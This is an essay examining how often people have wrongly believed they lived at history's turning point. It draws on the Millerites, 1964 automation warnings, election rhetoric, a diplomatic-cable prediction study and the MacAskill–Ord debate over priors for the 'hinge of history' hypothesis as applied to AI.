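The high ratings for investment and for the shift in forecasts seem too generous about independence, for the reasons Sarma and colleagues themselves give. The low rating for specific dates is much easier to defend. Changing the format of one survey question moved the answer by 17 years, and including a condition that many people leave out lowers the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible dates instead of choosing one. They think it matters little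 for this planning whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2030, but a lot that informed estimates have moved decades closer in about five years.

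## How often have people believed they lived at the turning point of history?

If AI transforms the world within a decade or two, people alive now will live through one of the great turning points in history. Many people in the past thought the same about their own time. Followers of the American Baptist preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. They based this on a verse in the Book of Daniel about 2,300 days, which they took to mean years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Judgment Day?* credits the exact date to another preacher in the movement, Samuel Snow. One follower, Henry Emmons, waited all that day and the next morning, then lay for two days "sick with disappointment", according to The Public Domain Review's *The End of the World as We (Didn't) Know It* (2025).

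Political claims are harder to check. In October 1793, France's revolutionary government replaced the Christian calendar with one that began at the founding of the republic the year before. Napoleon restored the old calendar in 1806. In 1989 the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggested in his essay "The End of History?" that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He meant that wars and elections would continue but no better system would replace liberal democracy, a claim that would take centuries to confirm.

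### Bombs, computers and the moon

By his own account, President Truman called the atomic bomb the greatest thing in history when he heard about Hiroshima in August 1945. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics and activists, declared that "mankind is at a historic conjuncture" and listed three simultaneous revolutions. These were "cybernation" (the combination of computers with self-regulating machines), nuclear weapons, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The committee thought cybernation would change production as much as the industrial revolution had, and would need less and less human labour.

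Unlike most such declarations, this one included figures. American output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. Private industry, by its own efforts, had produced only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. The committee warned that private job creation might soon nearly stop, and that Black unemployment could not be expected to fall substantially.

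By 1969, American unemployment was about 3.5%, and Black unemployment had also fallen substantially. The committee had relied on three years of productivity growth after a recession, a period when productivity often rises quickly. It had also dismissed the steady unemployment rate as misleading, because workers who had given up looking for jobs were no longer counted. This was a fair point about the statistics, but it meant that the committee treated even stable unemployment as evidence for its theory.

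Similar views were common among prominent people at the time. In *Future Shock*, Toffler reported a growing body of opinion that the present was the "second great divide in human history", comparable only with the move from barbarism to civilisation. The physicist George Thomson thought the nearest parallel was the invention of agriculture. Leon Bagrit, a computer manufacturer, called automation alone the greatest change in human history. The art philosopher Herbert Read found nothing comparable since the Stone Age. These people were all reacting to the same few decades of technology, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

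The economist Kenneth Boulding made a seemingly more objective argument. He observed that for many statistics on human activity, half of the all-time total dated from within living memory. But this is true of anything that keeps growing fast enough. If yearly output has always doubled every 25 years, so has the total ever produced, and half of that total always comes from the most recent 25 years. A 25-year-old in 1970, 1995 or 2020 could truthfully say that half of everything ever made dated from their own lifetime. Boulding's observation does distinguish the industrial era from the slow centuries before it, but it can't distinguish one generation within that era from another.

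On 24 July 1969, President Nixon greeted the Apollo 11 astronauts through the window of their quarantine unit aboard the USS Hornet, as a photograph in NASA's *President Nixon* (2018) shows. He told them it had been "the greatest week in the history of the world since the Creation", according to the Nixon Foundation.

Leaders of AI companies now write in similar terms. In a 2024 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people had learned to make increasingly capable AI out of computer chips, and that this might turn out to be the most consequential fact in history so far. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that humanity was entering a rite of passage that would test who we are as a species.

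| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1844: the world ends on 22 October | False | The day passed |
| French revolutionaries, 1793: a new era has begun | True of something smaller | The calendar lasted 12 years, though the revolution's political effects lasted much longer |
| Truman, 1945: the bomb is the greatest thing in history | Still open | Nuclear weapons could yet destroy civilisation |
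| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964: machines are making human labour unnecessary | Premature or false | Employment grew, but AI may still replace most labour |
| Nixon, 1969: the greatest week since the Creation | True of something smaller | Nobody has walked on the moon since 1972 |
| Toffler's experts, by 1970: the largest change since prehistory | True of something smaller, so far | Computers changed most jobs without ending the need for them |
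| Fukuyama, 1989: the end point of political evolution | Still open | A better system could appear at any time |
| Altman and Amodei, 2024–2026: AI is a decisive event for humanity | Still open | It depends on what AI does next |

Only the Millerites were plainly wrong, because only they named both an event and a day. Several of the other verdicts could change. If AI ends up doing nearly all paid work, historians may decide that the 1964 committee was right about the direction but at least sixty years early. If people settle other planets, Nixon's week may look much more important than it does now.

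### The most important election

American presidential elections allow a better test, because they can be counted and people have repeatedly made the same claim about them. In March 1864 a campaigner for Abraham Lincoln said there had been many important elections, "but never one so important as that now approaching". With the Civil War undecided, he may well have been right. In 1924 a Republican leader said the choice between Calvin Coolidge and John W. Davis was the most important since that war, a claim that is much harder to defend. Both examples come from History News Network's *Is This the Most Important Election in History?*, which reproduces a list compiled by the New York Times in 2004.

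Some politicians have called more than one election the most important of our lifetimes. Deseret News' *We're at a tipping point* (2024) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying this about the elections of 1996, 2020 and 2024. Joe Biden made versions of the claim in 2008, 2012 and 2016, according to a column in The Patriot Post (2020). These statements could all have been true when they were made, if each election mattered more than all the earlier ones.

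But the latest election can't usually be the most important of a voter's lifetime unless elections keep becoming more important. A 60-year-old American has lived through 15 presidential elections. If importance follows no trend, the latest has a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of being the most important. The Patriot Post's column cites a YouGov survey of more than 6,500 Americans in which seven in ten said the 2020 election was the most important of their lifetimes. Perhaps 2020 was exceptional. But if 60-year-olds gave that answer at the same rate in every election, about nine in ten of those who gave it would be wrong.

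In *The Most Important Election in History*, published in The American Scholar, Christopher Clausen singles out only four U.S. presidential elections as momentous: 1789, 1800, 1860 and 1932. He thinks most are much more like the 1924 election.

### A turning point that experts missed

People can also live through an enormous change without expecting it. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of Britain's early industrial revolution, all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth. The economic historian Tony Wrigley explains their reasoning on VoxEU. Food, wool, leather and timber all came from the land, and metals depended on it too, because smelting them required heat from wood or charcoal. Since the supply of land was fixed, a growing economy would have to farm worse soil or use the same soil more intensively, and returns to labour and capital would eventually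 fall. Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make the resulting low incomes permanent.

The argument was sound for any economy that ran on plants and muscle. Making as much iron with charcoal as Britain produced in the mid-nineteenth century would have required covering the whole country with woodland. But Britain was already escaping this limit. By Wrigley's figures, coal supplied about 61% of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1750s and 79% in the first decade of the 1800s. Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. While Smith was teaching at Glasgow, James Watt worked in the university's instrument workshop. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, finds no sign that Smith saw the transformation coming, and believes his contemporaries did not either.

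Slow economic growth is part of the explanation. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) discusses revised estimates by the historian Nicholas Crafts, which put growth in output per head at about 0.35% a year between 1760 and 1831. At that rate, output per head rises by about 15% over a 40-year working life, and a few bad harvests could easily hide the trend. Output per head hardly grew between 1760 and 1780.

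Smith also took a sensible outside view, seeing Britain as following the Netherlands, which had long been richer and more urban. Wrigley thinks he was right. England in 1800 had about the same shares of its workers in farming, industry and services as the Netherlands had had in the 1670s. The Dutch economy had then stalled, and the share of the Dutch population living in towns fell from 34% to 30% during the eighteenth century. Anyone who used this precedent to forecast Britain's future would have predicted stagnation. Although the Netherlands was the best reference class available, that forecast would have been wrong because the Dutch had never had steam engines to turn coal into mechanical power.

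Karl Marx's generation was the first to see clearly that output was rising fast and would probably go on rising. Times Higher Education's *Hands hidden, change unseen* observes that people in the late eighteenth century were much more aware of the political revolutions around them than of this growth. So the French could declare a new era in 1793 and still miss what was arguably the larger change. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were among the best-informed people of their time, though they were only three economists, and some inventor or mill owner may have guessed what was coming.

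### Why there is no clean base rate

Nobody can use cases like these to calculate what share of the generations that claimed to live at a turning point were right. As with technology forecasts, people remember the striking claims, and nobody compiles a list of the periods in which people thought their own time was fairly ordinary.

The New York Times list shows how uneven the record is. It has an entry for every presidential election from 1976 to 2004, but for only three of the 28 from 1864 to 1972. Seven of its 20 quotations are from 2004 alone, the year the newspaper published it. Earlier Americans may have made such claims less often, or a journalist in 2004 may have found recent quotations more easily. The history site Bunk gives some support to the second explanation, since a search of newspaper archives turned up many early examples. In 1813 a Massachusetts paper called a vote on a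 slate of now forgotten local candidates the most important election since the adoption of the Constitution. In 1923 a Tennessee paper called a vote on resurfacing the roads the most important election in the history of Greene County.

Even the famous quotations are not always reliable. The American Scholar presents the 1864 remark and another sentence as parts of one New York Times editorial, but History News Network attributes the remark to a campaigner and dates the other sentence to 1888.

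Counting phrases automatically is faster but creates other problems. The American Spectator's *The Most Important Election Since…* (2008) found "most important election" more than 1,000 times in one news database in 2008, up from 561 in 2006. The two years are hard to compare because 2006 had no presidential race, and a search like this also counts articles that mock the phrase.

Polls come closest to measuring how common such beliefs are, but they cover only recent years and mostly concern the end of the world. In a 2009 survey reported in Baptist Standard's *End of the world?*, 11% of 1,600 people agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. According to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the same in a more recent study. The two surveys differed in wording and sample, so the belief may not have become three times as common. In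 2022, Pew Research Center found that 39% of American adults believed "we are living in the end times", though a person can believe this without expecting the world to end in their lifetime.

A proper dataset would sample periods of history instead of starting from known claims. Researchers could divide the years since 1500 into 25-year blocks, take the same kinds of documents from each, such as sermons, newspapers and political speeches, and count how many writers called their own time a turning point, using a definition fixed in advance. Other researchers, who had not seen those counts, would judge how much each period had mattered. Comparing the two would show how common the claim was in both ordinary and pivotal periods.

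No one seems to have built such a dataset, and it would have a serious weakness. There may have been only one or two changes on the scale of the industrial revolution since 1500, so researchers could learn a lot about how often ordinary generations claim to live at a turning point, but they would have almost no data on how often pivotal generations do.

### How much the claim counts as evidence

deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle* urges commentators, especially those writing about AI, to assume by default that the present is not a particularly important time. The long list of earlier false alarms seems to support him. How strongly it does depends on how often pivotal generations claim to live at a turning point compared with ordinary ones, which a list of false alarms can't show.

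Suppose that 90% of pivotal generations and 60% of ordinary ones say they live at the turning point. The Bayes factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Someone with a 1% prior that their generation is pivotal starts with odds of 1:99. Hearing the claim raises the odds to 1.5:99, a probability of about 1.5%. The table shows the results for other invented rates.

| Pivotal generations that make the claim | Ordinary generations that make it | Bayes factor | A 1% prior becomes |
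|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.8% |

Each new false alarm is a reason to raise the estimated chance that an ordinary generation makes the claim, which brings the Bayes factor closer to 1. The factor falls below 1 only if pivotal generations are less likely to make the claim than ordinary ones. The example of the classical economists makes that a real possibility, but three people are too few to establish it.

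The answer also depends on what counts as a generation claiming to live at the turning point of history. In a country of 300 million people, someone will always make that claim. If one person is enough, every generation makes it, and it is worthless as evidence. A change in how many people believe it, or in which people do, could be more informative.

Evidence that is independent of the claim still counts in full. Suppose the same person with a 1% prior also learns something about AI that is 20 times more likely if this is a pivotal time. That evidence alone would raise the probability to 17%. Adding the claim would bring the odds to 30:99, a probability of 23%. But if people make the claim because they have seen the same evidence about AI, the probability should stay close to 17%.

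One way false alarms can still count against the present claim is that they may show real turning points are rarer than people think, which would lower the prior. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* objects that the right prior depends on the kind of event. A person who lives for 100 of humanity's 300,000 years has only about a 0.03% chance of seeing the largest asteroid strike. But new weapons capable of ending civilisation were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age.

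False alarms can also discredit particular kinds of evidence. The 1964 committee inferred a new era from three years of fast productivity growth, and because of that mistake, a similar burst today deserves less weight. The committee also cited the US labour secretary's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. Those machines could not have passed a high school exam, but current AI systems can, so that earlier mistaken comparison is much weaker evidence against claims about what AI can do now.

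## Can people judge the importance of their own time?

False alarms like the Millerites' and oversights like Adam Smith's might only show that people lacked information. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that complete information about the present would not have been enough. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it down. In May 1618 this chronicler would have recorded that Protestants threw three men out of a window of Prague Castle. But the chronicler could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could know how long the fighting would last.

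Danto called such statements narrative sentences because they describe an event by referring to later ones. Historians can hardly do without them. The chronicler would have recorded Isaac Newton's birth as just another birth, and a history of science that did the same would be a poor one.

*What Did Danto Show?* accepts the thought experiment but argues that this limit is not special to history and has little practical importance. When a group of animals splits off from its population, even a biologist with complete information can't tell whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens over many generations. She could still estimate how often such splits produce new species. Similarly, a well-informed observer in 1618 could have sensibly estimated the probability of a long war. Danto's argument rules out knowing how important the present will turn out to be, but some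 forecasts of its importance can still be better than others.

It is harder for people to allow for a concept they lack, because they can't give a probability to an explanation they haven't thought of. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils. They noticed none of the conspicuous signs that a glacier had shaped it, because they weren't thinking about glaciers.

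### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi et al., 2019) tested how well anyone could have forecast historical importance, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them (0.09%) for the official documentary history of American foreign policy. The task was to identify those cables from information available when they were sent.

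Because nobody had asked the diplomats which cables historians would want, Risi and Sharma scored each cable on how important it seemed at the time, using 22 markings such as its secrecy classification or a label requesting the attention of the president or secretary of state. Two historians read hundreds of cables and decided how much each marking should raise or lower the score. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia.

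Risi and Sharma measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cables that the historians chose) and recall (the share of the historians' choices that the method flagged).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect F1 score is 1. The table shows how the F1 score fell as Risi and Sharma added more ordinary cables. The last column is for a hypothetical judge who always flags 80% of the important cables and 5% of the ordinary ones.

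| Ordinary cables for each chosen one | F1 of the contemporary score | F1 of the invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (all cables) | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In every row, the invented judge flags 80% of important cables and 5% of ordinary ones. With 100 of each, 94% of the flags are right. With 100 important cables and 113,200 ordinary ones, the judge wrongly flags 5,660, and only 1.4% of the flags are right. The share of correct flags therefore falls mostly because important cables are rare. Risi and Sharma conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but a medical test for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms for the same reason, even though whether the patient has the disease is already settled.

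### The artificial chronicler

To approximate Danto's chronicler, Risi and Sharma trained a machine-learning model on the cables' text and many more of their markings. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and then used it to predict the choices for 1979. That year had 321,654 cables, of which the historians chose 168.

| | Cables flagged | Correct | Precision | Share of the 168 found |
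|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporary score | 770 | 17 | 2.2% | 10% |
| Model | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 16% |

Both results are poor in absolute terms but much better than chance. A cable picked at random had a 0.05% chance of being one of the 168, so the contemporary score did about 42 times as well as chance and the model about 260 times as well. The highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be chosen by the historians than the lowest-scoring ones. That is a large difference when the average chance is 0.09%, although Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) describes the score's link with the historians' choices as weak because the difference was only four points.

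The model's true precision may be higher. Of its 173 wrong flags, 83 were for cables on the same subjects as ones it had correctly flagged, and the historians had no reason to print every cable about a negotiation. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the precision to 55%. But the model learned from choices historians made decades after the events, and diplomats in 1979 didn't have those choices to learn from.

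The model's worst mistakes are more in line with Danto's argument. Among the cables the historians chose, it gave the second-lowest score to an unclassified administrative message about reviewing a policy against hiring gay people. Scholars now see that message as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. The model had few similar examples to learn from, and later events made the message's importance clearer.

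It was much easier to identify cables that would probably not matter. According to Scientific American, when Risi and Sharma adjusted the model to miss fewer important cables, it could discard 96% of the collection and still keep 80% of the cables the historians had chosen.

### Does this show that people exaggerate?

Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the study, told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". Risi and Sharma flagged 770 cables as historic using the cut-off on the contemporary score that gave the highest F1; the diplomats never called those cables historic themselves. The flags were wrong for 753 cables and missed another 151 that were historic. That seems to support Connelly, but a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses.

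An urgent marking also means that someone should read a cable soon, not that historians will want it. The two highest-scoring false alarms reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders, so a diplomat could have been right to restrict them even if no historian ever needed them. The study is good evidence that historical importance is hard to spot, but weak evidence that people exaggerate the importance of their own time.

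Emily Erikson, a Yale sociologist who did not take part in the study, pointed out to Scientific American that the historians' choices depended on the subjective views of a few people. Another team might have chosen different cables, in which case even a method that identified importance perfectly would have scored below 1.

Cables are also very different from eras, and poor precision among hundreds of thousands of cables doesn't imply equally poor precision among a few dozen generations. In the 1979 test, the historians' choices were about 43 times as likely as ordinary cables to be flagged by the contemporary score. Nobody knows whether people judge eras that well, but if they do, and one generation in twenty is pivotal, a Bayes factor of 43 would raise the probability that a flagged generation is pivotal from 5% to 69%.

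### How people rank events

In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the term "chronocentrism" for the belief that one's own time is far more important than any other. It is easy to accuse anyone who thinks the present is special of chronocentrism. Surveys of what people remember give some evidence of how they rank events.

In 1985, researchers asked 1,410 American adults to name one or two especially important national or world events or changes from the past 50 years. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Generations and Collective Memories*, found that different generations named different events, especially ones from their own adolescence and early adulthood. Schuman and Rodgers (2004), in *Cohorts, Chronology, and Collective Memories*, reanalysed the answers and found that people who were between 12 and 29 when John F. Kennedy was shot had about three times the odds of naming the assassination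 as everyone else. If 5% of other people named it, for example, about 14% of this group would. People who were already past their twenties in 1963 seldom named it, although they were also alive at the time.

*Generational Memory and the Critical Period* uses nine American surveys and data from six other countries, and largely confirms for past events that people tend to see those from their youth as especially important. This tendency favours the present only among people who are young now. A 25-year-old would be more likely to choose the rise of AI, and a 55-year-old the fall of the Berlin Wall. Corning and Schuman, in *Generations and Collective Memory*, also find that revolutions and other epochal events in a country can override the effect. Agreement between old and young people that something is a turning point is therefore more informative than the enthusiasm of the young alone.

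The most recent shock can also change how people rank earlier events. Schuman and Rodgers asked the question again in 2000 and 2001, and once more in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

| Event | Named before the attacks | Named after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September attacks | – | 47.4% |
| World War II | 19.7% | 28.2% |
| End of communism | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Computers and the internet | 9.9% | 4.8% |

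The end of communism had not become less important in those few months. Because people could name only two events, the attacks would have displaced some other answers, but that doesn't explain why more people named World War II. Schuman and Rodgers suggest that commentators reminded people of the war by comparing the attacks with Pearl Harbor. Opinions about technology were especially unstable. Among people interviewed both before and after the attacks, 61% of those who had first named World War II named it again, compared with 18% of those who had first named computers.

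Students in many countries also concentrate on the recent past. *Social representations of events and people in world history across 12 cultures* (Liu, Goldstein-Hawes and colleagues, 2005) found this in six Asian and six Western samples. In a follow-up, *Representing World History in the 21st Century*, Liu, Paez and colleagues (2009) asked about 1,600 students in 12 other countries which seven events they would teach in a world history seminar. On average, 72% of the events they named were from the twentieth or twenty-first century. The ten most common answers included the 11 September attacks in nine countries, the Iraq War in eight, and the Industrial Revolution in only six.

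Some of this emphasis is justified, since the past century included two world wars and most of the growth in world output. Ranking the Iraq War above the Industrial Revolution is harder to defend. The students answered between 2003 and 2006, when the war was in the news and too recent for most textbooks, so Liu and colleagues attribute its ranking to the mass media and word of mouth. But heavy coverage alone was not enough for a high ranking, since the 2004 Asian tsunami was in the top ten only in India and Indonesia, both of which it had struck.

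None of these studies is a controlled experiment. The tendency to give more weight to events from one's own youth has the best support, because people of different ages judged the same events and the pattern recurred in several countries. The preference for recent events is just as well documented, but it's unclear how much of it is a mistake. Chronocentrism in Fowles's sense remains more of an allegation, because these surveys asked people to rank events, not to compare their own era with others. Someone can name the 11 September attacks first and still think the nineteenth century mattered more than the twenty-first.

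### What contemporaries can get right

People sometimes recognise a historic event immediately. Risi and Sharma cite the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, which people called historic at the time and still do. They also note that within days of the storming of the Bastille, people were describing it as a legitimate act of popular revolution, although its full significance took years to develop. These examples can't show how often such judgments are right, because they leave out events that people called historic and then forgot.

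Measurable trends are easier to judge than single events. The importance of one cable may depend on later decisions, but the size of a trend so far is already fixed. Crafts estimates that British output per head grew by about 28% between 1760 and 1831. With good enough statistics, an economist in 1831 could have known this without foreseeing the rest of the century. The classical economists' mistake was therefore partly due to missing data, which is easier to fix than not knowing the future.

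But a trend doesn't show how long it will last, as the 1964 committee found with productivity. People can check whether AI is improving faster than it did five years ago, but to know whether this is the most consequential period in history, they would also have to know about every later period. Even MacAskill's less demanding test requires guessing what opportunities people will have in 2226.

People can also underrate a change that is already under way. In 1985, 3.5% of Americans named computers as especially important, while 11.3% named space exploration. By 2000, computers and the internet had risen to 9.9% and space exploration had fallen to 6.5%. Schuman and Rodgers attribute the increase in mentions of computers to direct experience, since about half of American households had a personal computer by then. If people mostly notice a technology's importance once they use it themselves,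 public opinion will lag behind developments in laboratories.

### Money, attention and friends

There is less evidence about how people's motives affect their judgement of their own era, but motives could bias it in either direction. AI companies have a reason to call this a decisive moment, because of the same incentives that affect their forecasts. So do charities that raise money to prevent an AI catastrophe. Publishers whose business AI threatens and investors who missed the boom have a reason to call AI a passing fashion. Even warnings from AI companies are not clearly against their interests, because a product that could endanger the world also sounds very powerful.

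Competition for attention probably favours dramatic claims. Risi and Sharma found that people used the phrase "historic moment" online more than 100 times a month. Few journalists could get an article published saying that the year had been ordinary. But once most commentators are excited, a sceptic can attract attention by disagreeing.

Social circles can also push people's judgement in either direction. A researcher whose friends all work on AI may hear every day that it will change everything, and she could lose some standing by doubting it. A researcher in a university department where people find such talk embarrassing faces the opposite pressure. That pressure may partly explain why the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were sceptical, though the company researchers may simply have seen better evidence.

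A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the person's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. It also helps to notice when people reach a conclusion they don't like. A radiologist who expects AI to take over her job within ten years has less reason to exaggerate than a company that sells the software, though she may also know less about how fast it is improving.

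## How improbable is it that this is the most important time?

Even people who judge their own era well need evidence before calling it the most important of all, and the more improbable the claim is to begin with, the more evidence they need. Estimates of its initial probability range from about one in twenty to one in a million trillion, partly because they concern different versions of the claim.

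Parfit called the present the hinge of history in 2011, pointing to how fast science and technology had changed the world. He thought people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. In his 2015 talk, he added that the observable universe fairly likely contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and Parfit said that "we could blow it".

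MacAskill treats this as a question of when to spend money. Suppose a donor who cares about the distant future can spend $1,000 now or invest it for successors who share her values. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow to about $17 million in 200 years. She should spend it now only if today's opportunities are far better than later ones. He therefore counts only direct spending when he measures influence. His version of the hypothesis requires being among the most influential people ever, which could mean being in the top million.

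### A random draw from everyone who will ever live

MacAskill's main argument against the hypothesis has four steps:

1. Before considering any evidence about their own position, people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption.
2. If humanity survives the next few centuries, the number of people will probably be astronomical.
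3. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is therefore tiny.
4. The evidence that people today are that influential is too weak to overcome such a prior.

If people knew nothing about their own strength, most would estimate their chance of being among the thousand strongest people in Britain by dividing 1,000 by the population. MacAskill uses the same method to set a prior for being among the million most influential people ever. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people per century, which makes ten thousand trillion people. Settling 0.1% of the galaxy's stars at the same density would make a trillion trillion. The prior is then one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is one in a hundred million.

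Raising a prior of one in a hundred million to a probability of 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, which gives a factor of around 3. Arguments that AI or engineered pathogens make this a decisive time are informal and mostly about events that haven't happened, so he doubts they deserve much more weight than the trial.

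People do accept very improbable things on ordinary evidence. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $10^{68}$, but someone who deals the cards face up rightly believes what she sees. If the cards came out in perfect order, though, she would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge hypothesis is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning is a much more mundane explanation for why someone might believe it. He says he might be biased himself, since he wants the world to take extinction more seriously.

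As an example of bias towards the present, he quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was the "one moment in ten thousand ages". The example is awkward because the moment really was unusually important, even if Li Si exaggerated. Qin did unify China, and later dynasties kept returning to the idea of a single empire.

### Two priors over 10,000 centuries

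The random-draw argument gives every century the same weight, apart from differences in population. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, rejected this in the discussion under MacAskill's 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Some events can happen only once. If humanity dies out, or one group fixes its values in place permanently, no later century can be decisive. If such an event has a 10% chance of happening in each century that begins without one, the chance that it happens in the first century is 10%, in the second 9%, and in the third 8.1%. Ord concluded that the prior should be lower for later centuries.

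The choice matters a great deal. Suppose civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries and this is the hundredth, counting from roughly the beginning of farming. With equal weights, the probability that this century is the most important is 0.01%, and it takes a Bayes factor of almost 10,000 to reach even odds. Now suppose instead that the second century gets half the weight of the first, the third a third, and so on. The weights add up to about 9.79, so

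$$P(\text{century } n) = \frac{1/n}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}} \approx \frac{1}{9.79\,n}$$

This gives the hundredth century a probability of about 0.10%, so evidence favoring it by a factor of about 980 is enough for even odds. That is still a lot of evidence, but ten times less.

The result also depends on when the count starts. The table keeps the total at 10,000 centuries.

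| Count starts with | This century is | Equal weights | Falling weights | Bayes factor for even odds, falling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industrial revolution | the 3rd | 0.01% | 3.4% | 28 |
| Farming | the 100th | 0.01% | 0.10% | 980 |
| *Homo sapiens* | the 2,000th | 0.01% | 0.005% | 20,000 |

Giving later centuries less weight doesn't always raise the prior for the hypothesis. If the count starts with the first humans, this century comes late enough to get less weight than it would under equal weights. MacAskill objected to this dependence on the start date, but equal weights have a similar problem because the prior then depends on the assumed end date of civilisation, and doubling the number of centuries halves it.

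Ord's own calculation used Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson adapted for AGI. If a decisive event has not happened in 2,000 centuries, the rule gives it about a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening in the next. Ord preferred a variant that halves this chance. But he thought it better to count lives than centuries, since far more people are alive now than in most of the past. He estimated that about one in twenty of all the people who had ever lived were alive in 2019. The next century then counts as about a twentieth of human history, which raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred variant. Mogensen uses figures of 7.7 billion people alive and at least 100 billion who have ever existed, which would make the share alive now as high as 7.7%.

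MacAskill replied in the 2019 discussion that, if applied to strength, the rule would have given the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. He added that if there will be exactly three people, the rule gives only a 75% chance that one of them is the most influential, when one of them must be. He also argued that the rule implies the decisive event should already have happened. Ord accepted this point, since Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without such an event.

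He answered that he would not use the rule for strength or beauty, where a later person can still break an earlier record. He also thought MacAskill's method proved too much, because it seemed to show, without any evidence about weapons or viruses, that there was almost no chance of extinction in the next century.

In the later paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring". He agrees that there are reasons to expect early people to have more influence, but would rather treat these reasons as evidence than build them into the prior. In principle, this choice shouldn't change the final probability as long as each reason counts once, so the answer depends on how much weight the reasons deserve. Ord's general point that earlier centuries should get more weight seems right, and MacAskill has some sympathy for it. The 5% figure is much less secure because it depends on a rule that does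 badly when applied to the past. Another participant in the discussion combined several simple patterns and gave the next ten centuries about 2% in total, or 0.2% each.

A donor may mainly need to know whether this century is more influential than any of the next nine, since nobody can reliably send money a million years ahead. If all ten centuries are equally likely to be the most influential, the prior is 10%, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 raises that to even odds. MacAskill considers a version of this restricted claim and still finds it unlikely, because he thinks most arguments for the present being special apply equally well to the next few centuries. That may be true, but a prior of 10% is far higher than the chance of winning a lottery.

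### What if the future is short?

The priors so far assume that humanity has a long future. In his 2019 post, MacAskill assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years. This gave an expected future of a million centuries, so he set the prior at one in a million. William Kiely, who took part in the online discussion, and later Mogensen pointed out that he should have worked out the prior for each possible length of the future and then averaged those priors.

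Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there are 10,000 centuries still to come, including this one. If $N$ is the number of centuries, then

$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(N)} = \frac{1}{9{,}000.1} \approx 0.011\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 10\%$$

The correct figure, on the right, is about 900 times larger. The difference is far greater for people than for centuries. Mogensen calculates that if there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior for being among the million most influential people from now on is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

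In March 2020, MacAskill added a correction to the 2019 post, calling his statement of the prior "mistaken". He now restricts the argument to the combined claim that this is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. In the example above, that combined claim has a probability of only 0.009%, so his prior still holds for it.

But it holds because it leaves out extinction, the danger Parfit worried about most. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, so that someone who fears extinction can also accept the hypothesis. The prior for that version is no longer tiny.

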